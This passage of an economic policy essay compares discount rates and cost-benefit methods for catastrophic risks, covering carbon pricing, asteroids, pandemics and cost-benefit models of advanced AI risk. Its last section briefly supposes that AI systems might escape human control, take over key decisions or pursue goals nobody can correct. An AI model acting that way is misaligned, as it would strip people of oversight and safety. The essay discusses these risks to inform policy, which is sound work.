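The two approaches give nearly the same value for a mild recession, but for a collapse the 2023 approach gives a value four times as high. These figures cover only lost spending and exclude any deaths. An agency can still depart from risk neutrality under the restored 2003 text, but it has to explain why.

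### The price of a ton of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the total future damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide, discounted to the present. The table gives official US estimates for a ton emitted in 2020.

| Source of estimate | Damage counted | Discount rate | Cost per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Trump administration | United States | 7% | about $1 |
| First Trump administration | United States | 3% | about $7 |
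| Federal working group, 2021 | whole world | 3% | $51 |
| Federal working group, 2021 | whole world | 2.5% | $76 |
| EPA, 2023 | whole world | 2.5% | $120 |
| EPA, 2023 | whole world | 2% | $190 |

At a 3% discount rate, counting damage worldwide rather than only in the United States raises the estimate about sevenfold, roughly as much as lowering the rate from 7% to 3%. The 2003 Circular focuses on effects on Americans and has agencies report effects abroad separately, while the 2023 version allowed agencies to use a global total in some cases. Cordes suggested an intermediate approach, counting foreign benefits at the amount Americans would pay to provide them, which is probably less than a dollar for each dollar of benefit.

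Between 2021 and 2023, the estimated social cost of carbon at a 2.5% discount rate rose by almost 60%, mainly because the EPA used newer models of the climate and the damage from climate change. Lowering the rate from 2.5% to 2% then added almost another 60%. The comparison is slightly rough because the EPA's rates vary with economic growth after the first years.

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates. In May the White House told agencies to put a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions only where a law plainly required it. When an agency leaves out the damage from these emissions, as the EPA did when it repealed its vehicle standards, an official discount rate of 2% or 7% makes no difference to how that damage is counted.

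### Britain's declining rate

The British Treasury's Green Book sets out how departments should appraise spending and regulation. Until 2003 it based the discount rate on what money could earn in the private sector, according to HM Treasury. It then switched to a version of the Ramsey rule, which gave a rate of 3.5%. This was the sum of 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for catastrophic risk and 2% for growth (2% growth multiplied by an exponent of 1). The rate fell to 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that.

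HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* explains that the extra 1% could cover events such as natural disasters that disrupt a project's benefits. Over a century, the extra 1% removes 63% of a benefit's value. This deduction is reasonable for a road, which is useless if a disaster destroys it, but strange for a project that guards against disasters, since people need that project most when a disaster happens.

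Freeman and Groom, whom the Treasury appointed in December 2025, recommended treating the two kinds of project differently. They started with the Ramsey rule, lowered growth to 1.5%, raised the exponent to 1.25 and subtracted 0.5% for the possibility of rare economic disasters:

0.5% + (1.25 × 1.5%) − 0.5% = 1.875%

After comparing this with bond yields, a survey and other countries' practice, they settled on 2% for benefits that are certain. They would add 1 percentage point for ordinary projects, whose benefits tend to be larger in good times. For projects that protect society from severe shocks, such as pandemic preparedness, they would subtract 0.5 percentage points, which gives 1.5%. They also worked on the survey in which economists' median recommendation was 2%, so the two results are not fully independent.

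The next table shows what the different schedules make of a benefit of 1 billion, in pounds or dollars.

| Schedule | Value today if 30 years away | Value today if 100 years away |
|---|---|---|
| US, 7% | 131 million | 1.2 million |
| US, 3% | 412 million | 52 million |
| US, 2% (2023 default) | 552 million | 138 million |
| UK before the 2026 review | 356 million | 51 million |
| UK review, ordinary projects | 412 million | 78 million |
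| UK review, protection against disasters | 640 million | 339 million |

A declining rate is not necessarily low. Over a century, the old British schedule gives almost the same value as a flat 3%. Norway also uses a declining schedule, which its finance ministry set in 2014 at 4% for the first 40 years, 3% up to year 75 and 2% after that. That schedule gives a value of about 45 million, slightly less than the old British one.

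Headline rates can also mislead because some benefits are discounted at a different rate. Britain's headline rate was 3.5%, but it discounted health benefits at 1.5%. The delayed pollution limit fails at 3.5% but passes at 1.5%, where its benefits are worth about $1.48 billion. Freeman and Groom would discount health at the ordinary rate but let its value rise with income, which has a similar effect.

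More controversially, they would stop departments from testing other discount rates. This would prevent officials from picking whichever rate suits their project, but it would also hide how close some decisions are. For anything beyond 125 years, they would abandon the standard schedule and have analysts directly examine the project's effects on people's wellbeing, because tiny changes in the rate make an enormous difference over such long periods.

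The government announced the new headline rate of 3% in its autumn Budget. It accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part (University of York, 2026). HM Treasury updated *The Green Book* (2013) in October 2026 to reflect the new approach.

### Market data or politics

Discount rates have not simply followed party politics. Republican presidents lowered them in the United States, where the cut to 7% came under George H. W. Bush and the 3% rate under George W. Bush. The British rate stayed at 3.5% under both Labour and Conservative governments, even though it relied on a growth figure from 1949 to 1999 that had become too optimistic.

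Lower bond returns explain most of the cut in the US discount rate from 3% to 2%, but not why it happened in 2023. Returns had been low for two decades, and the cut came under an administration that wanted stronger climate policy. President Biden's officials also dropped 7% as a standard rate, which was a decision about method rather than an update of the data.

The 2025 reversal fits the political explanation much better. The administration restored the 7% rate, which it could have justified by arguing that rules displace private investment. But it also dropped 2% as the estimate of how people value the future and brought back a 3% rate based on bond returns from before 2003.

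Britain's new rate depends on judgment as well as data. Lower growth reduced it by half a percentage point and the allowance for rare disasters reduced it by another half, but the higher exponent and rounding added half a point back. The reviewers kept the extra 1% but gave a completely different reason for it. Their estimates of that figure ranged from 0.5%, using a model of welfare, to 1.9%, using market returns, so keeping it at 1% was partly a choice.

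Regular updates would make it harder for a government to keep an outdated rate because it likes the results. The 2023 Circular A-4 scheduled updates every three years for this purpose, as the law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes, but the Trump administration withdrew the Circular before the first one was due. Britain has now committed to a review every five years.

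## Models of rare catastrophes

A discount rate is useful only after someone has estimated how large and how likely a future loss is. When the loss is the end of humanity, nobody can take those estimates from experience.

The American judge Richard Posner was one of the first to argue that governments should apply cost-benefit analysis to rare catastrophes. In *Catastrophe* (2004), he considered threats including asteroid impacts and accidents in high-energy physics experiments. According to *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), he thought the method could help even when analysts can set only wide bounds on the probability.

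The risk from asteroids is fairly easy to value. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, and the OECD's average value of a statistical life (VSL) for the world is $2.7 million, so the loss comes to about $22 quadrillion. Researchers put the yearly chance of an impact that wipes out humanity at between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 million. Removing that chance for one year is therefore worth between $22 million and $216 million, which a government could compare with the cost of tracking asteroids. The VSL works reasonably well here because the risk to each person is tiny. These figures leave out everyone who would have been born later.

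### Dangers that nobody learns from

Legal scholar Jonathan Wiener calls the neglect of rare catastrophic risks the "tragedy of the uncommons". In the better-known tragedy of the commons, people use up something they share, such as a fishery. CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of a lecture by Wiener, notes that societies can learn from experience to prevent this overuse. They can't learn in the same way from a catastrophe that has never happened.

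Wiener (2016) argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* that the inability to learn by trial and error is a better reason for acting early against rare catastrophes than uncertainty is. A government unsure about a pollutant can set a limit, watch what happens and adjust it, but it may not get a second attempt after a global catastrophe.

Wiener also expects experts to worry more than the public about these risks, whereas the public usually worries more about vivid dangers such as plane crashes. Public alarm would then be a poor guide to which catastrophes deserve attention. But officials would have to rely on experts whose forecasts nobody has been able to check, and some of those experts may have chosen their field because they were already worried.

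### A calculation for the next decade

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, apply the US government's ordinary method of cost-benefit analysis to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and disasters caused by AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Their proposals include vaccine prototypes, safer laboratories, arms control, AI safety research and a network to check wastewater for new pathogens.

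They add up costs of about $320 billion over ten years and round this up to $400 billion. Almost all of it is for preventing pandemics, including about $122 billion for the wastewater network. They then value the benefits to Americans as follows.

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Cut in the ten-year risk of a global catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points |
| An American's chance of dying if one happens | at least 5 in 9 |
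| Expected American lives saved, out of 330 million people | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, discounted for ten years at 7% | $646 billion |

The benefits exceed the cost by $246 billion. Several assumptions make the measures look worse than they probably are. Shulman and Thornley use the lowest value of a statistical life in the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, and assume the government pays everything now but gets no benefit until the end of the decade. They also leave out foreigners and smaller disasters. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and those years alone are worth about $517 billion.

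The result depends much more on the 0.1-percentage-point figure. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that match everything known about ours but differ in what is unknown. They claim the measures would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of those worlds. The thought experiment makes the claim easier to picture but adds no evidence for it.

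The measures break even if they cut the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate than 0.1, which would raise the benefits to about $3.2 trillion. If a sceptic's estimate of 0.01 points is right, the benefits would be only $65 billion.

The size of the original risk matters too. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, Shulman and Thornley put the chance of a global catastrophe from the three sources at 17% over the next century, or about 1.85% per decade. A cut of 0.1 percentage points would then mean preventing about one in 18 catastrophes, which does not sound too ambitious. But if the true risk were below 0.06% per decade, even eliminating it would not be worth the cost.

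The argument for the pandemic measures, which cost about $30 billion a year, is stronger. One estimate puts the total cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so the yearly chance is roughly 1%. Cutting it to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year. Officials would still have to judge whether the measures can prevent a fifth of such pandemics, but they would not need to guess how often something unprecedented will happen.

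### Leaving out the far future

Many people who want to prevent human extinction care mainly about the enormous number of people who might live in the future. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* takes this approach, using a zero discount rate in its main model and a horizon on the scale of a million years.

Shulman and Thornley object that the argument would justify far too much. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 8 billion people alive at a time and each living for 80 years. That makes 100 trillion future people. Lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in a billion would save 100,000 of them on average. At a VSL of $10 million, the argument would justify a government spending $1 trillion on that reduction.

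A government that followed this reasoning might pay researchers to abandon slightly risky technologies, or build isolated underground colonies. It would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to fund these measures. Shulman and Thornley think no democratic government could sustain such a policy, because most voters care only to a limited extent about whether future generations exist.

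They also think it would add little safety. Suppose engineered pathogens have a 10% chance of starting a large outbreak this decade, and any such outbreak has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity never recovers. The total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories that halved the chance of an outbreak would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point. If the wastewater network had already halved the chance of an outbreak becoming an existential catastrophe, the same laboratories would reduce the total risk by only a quarter of a point. The cheapest measures would come first and make the expensive ones less useful.

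This argument is about what governments can do with other people's money, and it doesn't prove that future people don't matter. Someone who thinks extinction is vastly worse than 5 billion deaths will still find that the calculation leaves out most of the loss. Shulman and Thornley respond by counting what citizens would pay to protect the long-term future. If Americans would each pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could rebuild.

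But that figure might be no more stable than the $25 that shoppers offered for birds. In one survey they cite, 23% of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today's.

### When the expected loss has no limit

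Shulman and Thornley consider a single kind of outcome. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that when an analyst counts every possible loss, including losses far worse than any on record, the expected loss can be infinite. He called this result the dismal theorem.

The theorem combines steep risk aversion with a fat tail. As in the Ramsey rule, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to C^−η, where C is consumption. If η is 2, people left with a hundredth of their consumption value an extra dollar 10,000 times as much as before. This value grows without limit as consumption falls towards zero.

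The fat tail comes from limited data. An analyst who knew exactly how much outcomes vary might describe them with a bell curve, but in practice the analyst has to estimate the variation from the available observations. Allowing for error in that estimate turns the bell curve into a Student's t-distribution, which looks much the same in the middle but gives extreme outcomes a far higher probability.

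Weitzman measures the stakes by how much people would give up today for one extra unit of consumption in the future, which is

β × E[C^−η]

where β allows for pure time preference and E means the average over all outcomes. The table shows why this average can explode. It uses a bell curve and a t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom, roughly what an analyst with ten observations would use. Both spread much more widely than any sensible forecast, which makes the pattern easier to see.

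| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra dollar | Chance with a bell curve | Chance × value | Chance with a fat tail | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a tenth or less | 100 | 1 in 94 | 1.1 | 1 in 45 | 2.2 |
| a hundredth or less | 10,000 | 1 in 485,000 | 0.02 | 1 in 2,060 | 4.9 |
| a thousandth or less | 1,000,000 | 1 in 400 billion | 0.0000025 | 1 in 48,000 | 21 |

With the bell curve, the worst losses soon add almost nothing to the total, but with the fat tail, each row adds more than the one before, so the total grows without limit. More data make the tail thinner, but with any finite amount of data, the value of a dollar eventually grows faster than the probability shrinks as losses get worse. Changing β doesn't make the total finite either, because any positive number times infinity is infinite. Weitzman therefore thought that economists arguing about Stern's and Nordhaus's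 discount rates might be neglecting a bigger question.

He applied this to global warming using what he called crude ballpark numbers. Based on 22 studies and an allowance for gases released by thawing soils, he assumed that over roughly two centuries the planet had a 5% chance of warming by more than 10°C and a 1% chance of warming by more than 20°C.

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. A fat tail alone does not make the expected loss infinite. Earthquake damage may have a fat tail, but a single earthquake cannot destroy more than the region it shakes. The expected loss also stays finite if the value of an extra dollar stops rising at some level of poverty, or if consumption cannot fall below some minimum. Nordhaus agreed, however, that Weitzman had made an important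 point about how analysts choose probability distributions.

Weitzman had already accepted that a limit on losses removes the infinity. His concern was that the answer then depends on where the analyst puts the limit. He set his own by treating the end of civilisation like a person's death and giving it a price, λ, similar to a VSL but measured in multiples of yearly consumption. For one person's death, he thought λ was around 100. For civilisation he could say only that it was presumably much higher. If η is 2, his model implies that to remove a chance q of the catastrophe, people would give up this share of their consumption:

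qλ / (1 + qλ)

| Chance of catastrophe | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 | λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| 0.05% | 5% | 33% | 83% |
| 0.005% | 0.5% | 5% | 33% |

Weitzman gives the 83% figure himself. The formula depends only on the product of q and λ, and nobody has good evidence about either, so an official could use the model to justify spending almost nothing or almost everything.

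Nordhaus seems right that the infinity comes from assumptions an analyst can reasonably reject, and Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities. But Weitzman's practical warning still seems right. An analyst who leaves out the worst few per cent of outcomes because the science is weak is assuming that their probability is zero, and there is even less evidence for that assumption.

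### Several catastrophes at once

Even if every prevention programme is worthwhile on its own, a government could be wrong to pay for them all. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) gives an example with two disasters, each of which is certain to halve future consumption unless prevented. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, now and in the future. People would give up as much as 40% to prevent one of them, so each programme passes a cost-benefit test.

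The table sets today's consumption without any programme at 1. Martin and Pindyck use an η of 2 and no discounting, so the loss of wellbeing is the sum of 1 divided by consumption today and 1 divided by consumption later.

| Disasters prevented | Consumption today | Consumption later | Loss of wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.25 | 5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | 4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | 4.73 |

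Preventing only one of the two disasters is the best choice, even though they are identical. After paying for the first programme, people have only 65% of their consumption left, so giving up another 35% of it for the second hurts more, and they would pay at most 33%.

Other dangers also affect the value of the first programme. People would pay 40% to prevent the first disaster, but only 33% if the second did not exist. The second disaster would make them poorer, and poorer people have more to fear from losing half of what they have left.

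Small disasters can create the same problem if there are enough of them. Suppose preventing each one costs 1.5% of consumption and is worth 2%. Martin and Pindyck calculate that a government should prevent only 17 of them if η is 2, and only 6 if η is 4.

They also try the method on seven real dangers, using figures they call speculative. With η at 2, the best policy in their model is to prevent a deadly pandemic, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With η at 4, the best policy includes preventing the climate catastrophe but no longer includes preventing bioterrorism or storms. A climate catastrophe is unlikely in their model but very damaging, so it matters more to people who are more averse to severe losses.

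This is a good reason to plan very expensive programmes together, but it hardly affects Shulman and Thornley's proposal. Spending $400 billion over ten years would take a little more than 0.1% of US output, too little to make other spending much more painful. Martin and Pindyck assume that stopping a pandemic like the 1918 flu would cost 2% of output every year, or about $600 billion for the United States. Shulman and Thornley, who want to reduce the risk rather than eliminate it, would spend a twentieth of that on pandemics. Martin and Pindyck call their figure a best guess because they knew of no estimates.

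### Avoiding the worst outcome

All these models need probabilities. An official who has none could instead choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule that decision theorists call maximin.

Sunstein spent years criticising people for fixating on worst cases, but in *Averting Catastrophe* (2021) he defended maximin for some decisions. His case is strongest when officials cannot assign probabilities, the worst outcome is disastrous, and avoiding it costs fairly little. The hypothetical accident that would kill 2 million people could be such a case. Maximin would then favour paying $1.2 billion for the safety measure, because wasting that money is a less bad worst outcome than 2 million deaths.

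Maximin gives the same answer even if the measure costs $1.2 trillion, however unlikely the accident is. Sunstein's limits on the rule therefore matter, but an official who asks whether the cost is low enough is already thinking about probability. Break-even analysis makes that judgment explicit. At a VSL of $10 million, the accident would be a loss of $20 trillion, so spending $1.2 billion is worthwhile if it removes at least a 1 in 17,000 chance of the accident. An official may be able to say whether the danger is greater than that without being able to name a probability.

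A precaution can also have its own worst case. Zeckhauser and Sunstein suggest that strict airport security may cost lives if it persuades people to drive, because driving is much more dangerous than flying. When a sniper was shooting people around Washington in October 2002, some residents drove long distances to buy petrol in Virginia, which almost certainly increased their risk of dying.

Wiener warns that precautions against one catastrophe could create another. For example, replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power might help more countries build nuclear weapons. Weitzman likewise asks how the fat tail of climate change compares with those of nuclear power and large-scale climate engineering. Maximin is supposed to let an official decide without knowing how likely each outcome is. But if both acting and not acting could end in disaster, and the disasters are equally bad, the official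 still has to ask which is more likely.

### When the multiplication stops helping

Multiplying a tiny probability by a huge loss is useful if the decision stays the same across every probability the evidence allows. For asteroids, the estimates differ by a factor of ten, but they rest on known orbits and the record of past impacts. A programme costing $5 million a year that removed most of the danger would pass a cost-benefit test at either end of the range, and one costing $5 billion would fail at both.

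Posner's other example, a physics experiment that destroys the Earth, has no such record. If the chance could be anywhere from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a trillion, the expected loss is anywhere from $2.2 billion to $22,000. Calculating the expected loss more carefully would not narrow this range, and counting future generations would raise both figures without bringing them closer together.

Officials can still look for evidence about how the disaster would happen. Cosmic rays, some with more energy than any accelerator can produce, have been striking the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Weitzman similarly thinks genetically modified crops are unlikely to overrun wild plants, because natural selection has already tested countless mutations and kept only the fittest. He found no comparable reassurance about climate change, because he knew of no earlier case in which so much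 greenhouse gas had entered the atmosphere so quickly.

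## Cost-benefit estimates for the risks of advanced AI

Some researchers fear that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control or help someone make a weapon that kills most of humanity. Neither has happened, so analysts have no record of past events comparable to the one they use to estimate the risk of asteroid impacts. Economists have still built cost-benefit models of these AI risks, using probabilities that come mostly from opinion.

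### Probabilities without a track record

Opinions about the risk differ enormously. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) collects most of the estimates below. The survey result comes from *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), and the 75% figure comes from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026).

| Who | Estimated chance of an AI catastrophe |
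|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime campaigner on AI risk | over 95% |
| AI Futures Project, a forecasting group (worked example, 2026) | 75% if development runs at full speed |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 50% |
| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic | 10–25% |
| More than 2,500 AI researchers in a survey | median of 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, March 2026 | about 3% by 2100 |
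| "Superforecasters", people with good records on shorter-range questions | 0.38% |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | under 0.01% |

The figures are not strictly comparable. Some refer to extinction and others to a permanent loss of control, and they cover different periods.

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, but human extinction can happen only once. As with other rare disasters, a decade without extinction would barely help us choose between an expert who had put the risk for that decade at 1% and one who had put it at 10%. Metaculus users also have a reason to predict survival, because their points would be worthless if everyone died.

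*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that forecasts beyond about five years are almost useless for policy, and that estimates should start from the historical rate of human extinction, which is zero. The warning about forecasts is fair, but the case for starting from the historical rate is less persuasive, because that rate is weak evidence about the risk from a new technology.

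Breaking the risk into steps makes the guesses easier to inspect. Growiec and Prettner use

p = p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄]

where p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all human work arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over the main decisions, p₃ the chance that its goals conflict with human welfare, and p₄ the chance that goals which start out well go wrong later and nobody can correct them. Setting all four at 50% gives a risk of 19%. Setting them at 100%, 30%, 30% and 50% gives 20%. Growiec and Prettner invented these inputs to match experts' totals, since they knew of no survey that had asked experts for the separate steps.

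### How much to spend on safety

Jones asks what share of GDP, s, a country should spend on reducing the risk, and derives

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the value of a statistical life, $10 million, divided by the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year, or about 180. In Jones's rough case, the effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, so multiplying them by the value of life gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018. That implies spending about 1.8% of GDP, or roughly $500 billion a year in the United States. Shulman and Thornley proposed spending less than $500 billion over a decade.

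The full model allows for diminishing returns. In the baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones gives no value to future generations in this baseline, which produces the first result below.

| Assumptions | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
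|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| VSL of $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, including risks from 0% to 2%. The optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33% of the runs, mostly when the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. In the baseline case, the optimal amount also falls to zero if spending is only a fifth as effective.

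The baseline result fails a simple check, at least in the March 2025 draft that contains these figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of output, or about $134,000 per person. In the model, this spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, about a quarter of the cost.

The likely cause is a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption but seems to count ten years of sacrifice as one. If both are measured in decades, even the first dollars spent in the baseline return less than half their cost, so the best amount to spend is zero. The rough case has a similar problem. Its 1.8% makes sense as a single year's spending, which is 0.18% a year when spread over a decade. Jones nevertheless concludes in the published chapter that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified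 in most scenarios.

This doesn't show that spending on AI safety is a waste. Lowering every American's risk of death by one percentage point would save 3.3 million lives on average, worth $33 trillion, so any programme that does it for less passes a cost-benefit test. In Jones's baseline, initial spending reduces risk at a cost of about $81 trillion per percentage point. Shulman and Thornley's measures, which also cover pandemics and nuclear war, cost $4 trillion per point. Both figures are assumptions, and the twentyfold difference between them determines whether the spending passes the test.

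### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones uses the Covid-19 pandemic as a benchmark. The virus killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting their activity. If AI is at least as dangerous, giving up a similar share of GDP to reduce the risk might be reasonable.

The pandemic was short, however, and giving up 4% of one year's GDP is equivalent to giving up 0.4% a year for a decade. Also, nobody chose 4% as the right price, and Jones accepts that there is little reason to think it was. Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow had earlier calculated that people would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic that killed 0.44% of them.

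The bigger difference is that people in 2020 knew that staying at home reduced infections, and could watch the number of cases fall within weeks. A company that doubles its spending on AI safety cannot observe whether this lowers the chance of extinction. The victims' ages also make the comparison misleading, but in the other direction, because Covid-19 mostly killed old people, whereas extinction would also kill the young, who have more years left to lose. The pandemic does show that a country will make large sacrifices to avoid a danger that people can see.

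### How much risk faster growth could justify

An earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), asks whether people should use a dangerous AI at all. Suppose it raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. In Jones's simple model, people should keep using it as long as

yearly risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. That multiple is about 6 today, because Americans value a year at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000. The left side is then 6%, which is less than 10%, so they should start.

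As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them, and they should stop when the multiple reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on η, the exponent from the Ramsey rule that measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as income rises.

- If η is 1, the multiple is 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption compared with today. It reaches 10 when people are 55 times as rich. That takes 40 years, and by then the risk has added up to 33%.
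- If η is 2, the multiple is 7c − 1. It reaches 10 when people are 57% richer, after 4.5 years and a total risk of 4%.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the left side starts at 12% and people should never use the AI, whichever value of η is right.

Jones also works out the largest one-time risk of extinction that people should accept for growth of 10% a year instead of 2%.

| η | AI only speeds up growth | AI also halves death rates |
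|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When η is above 1, extra consumption can raise satisfaction only up to a ceiling. If η is 2, even infinite wealth would justify an extinction risk of only 7.1%. Longer lives avoid this ceiling because the extra years are the same kind of benefit as the years that extinction would take away. In the right-hand column, people live 200 years on average instead of 100.

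The estimates in that column strongly support using AI, but they assume that there is no safer way to get the longer lives. If waiting five years would halve the risk, the right comparison would be between using AI now and using it later, and accepting a 29% risk now might look reckless. Jones acknowledges that delay could be worthwhile. The model also counts a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and many people would disagree.

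Growiec and Prettner reach a much more cautious answer. They assume that AI takes over and raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, that η is 1.5, and that people discount future wellbeing at 3% a year. If misaligned AI would kill everyone immediately, they find that people should accept at most a 0.28% risk of it. With η at 1, the limit rises to 45%. If extinction were certain but delayed, AI would be worth having only if people survived for at least 196 years.

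The 0.28% depends heavily on an assumption about how well off people already are. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, as if a person could live on a dollar a year. More wealth would add almost nothing to the welfare of people that far above the minimum, but they would lose a great deal by dying, so the model values a year of life at about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's figure of 6. Using 6 and leaving everything else unchanged raises the tolerated risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

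Both figures are below some of the experts' estimates, so Growiec and Prettner's warning might still hold after the correction. But someone who trusts the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would reject the AI under the original assumption and accept it under the revised one.

### The case against regulating now

The legal scholar John McGinnis thinks there is "an overwhelming case against the current regulation of AI for existential risks". According to Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, he argues that AI's benefits are large and certain, while experts disagree about whether it threatens humanity at all. Because regulation would slow progress, he concludes that governments should wait until they know more. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *It's time to bring reason to emotional AI debates* similarly argues that regulators should show that a problem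 exists before they compare solutions.

McGinnis is right that an analysis has to count the lost benefits, and Jones's figures for longer lives suggest they could be enormous. But avoiding an unlikely loss can be worth more than a likely gain. A 90% chance of gaining $1 trillion is worth $900 billion. At $10 million per life, removing a 0.1% chance that all 330 million Americans die is worth $3.3 trillion, while removing a 0.01% chance is worth $330 billion. So whether the benefits outweigh the danger depends on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody can calibrate.

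Druzin and colleagues respond by invoking the precautionary principle, under which governments should not wait for proof before acting against serious or irreversible harm. They cite a representative of small island states who argued in 1991 that by the time dangerous climate change was proven, it might already be killing the islanders. Waiting for evidence makes sense if it will come before the harm, but with AI it might come too late.

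This is a good reason to act before there is proof, but it gives little help in deciding how much to give up. Druzin and colleagues also suggest requiring companies to fully understand their products' dangers, including any threat to human existence, before selling them. Taken literally, that would amount to a ban, because no company could prove that a new kind of AI will never contribute to a catastrophe. They concede that a general reversal of the burden of proof lacks enough international support.

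One economic argument for regulation does not require extra caution. Suppose releasing a model early would earn a company $1 trillion but add one percentage point to the chance that everyone dies. The expected loss of American lives would be valued at $33 trillion, but the company's owners would bear only a small part of that loss. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models such a race and finds that companies may rush ahead even when the expected result is a loss. McGinnis would have to show that regulation is worse than the decisions companies make under this pressure.

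### What a $10 billion rule would have to achieve

Break-even analysis might seem to avoid the need for a probability. At a VSL of $10 million, the deaths of all 330 million Americans would be a loss of $3.3 quadrillion. A rule costing $10 billion therefore pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by

$10 billion / $3.3 quadrillion ≈ 0.000003,

or about 3 in a million. The cost comes to $30 per person.

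The threshold is so low that almost any rule seems to meet it. If the original risk is 1%, the rule has to remove only one part in 3,300 of it. Supporters could claim this for a rule requiring companies to publish their models, so that outsiders can find the faults, or for a rule forbidding publication, so that terrorists can't use the models. At least one of these claims is probably wrong, and a rule that raises the risk by 3 in a million does $10 billion of harm on top of its cost. A testing requirement could raise the risk that much if it took a company's best safety researchers away from their work or let a less careful rival get ahead.

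An analyst can make more progress by estimating how a rule would work. If a rule requires outside testing of new models, for example, it reduces the risk of catastrophe by the chance that a model would otherwise cause one, times the chance that testers notice the danger, times the chance that the company then stops.

| Chance of catastrophe without the rule | Testers notice | Company stops | Risk removed | Verdict |
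|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 10 in a million | passes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1% | 1 in a million | fails |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 50% | 2.5 in a million | just fails |

Nobody can observe the values in the first column, but researchers could study the next two. They could plant known faults in models and count how many the testers find, and regulators could record what companies do after bad results. If companies almost never stop after a bad result, officials would know that the rule needs enforcement powers.

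Official estimates of how far an AI rule would reduce the risk of catastrophe are hard to find, partly because few early rules were about catastrophe. Druzin and colleagues found in early 2025 that neither the European Union's AI Act nor President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which the Trump administration revoked, directly confronted the risk of extinction. California's legislature passed a bill aimed at catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

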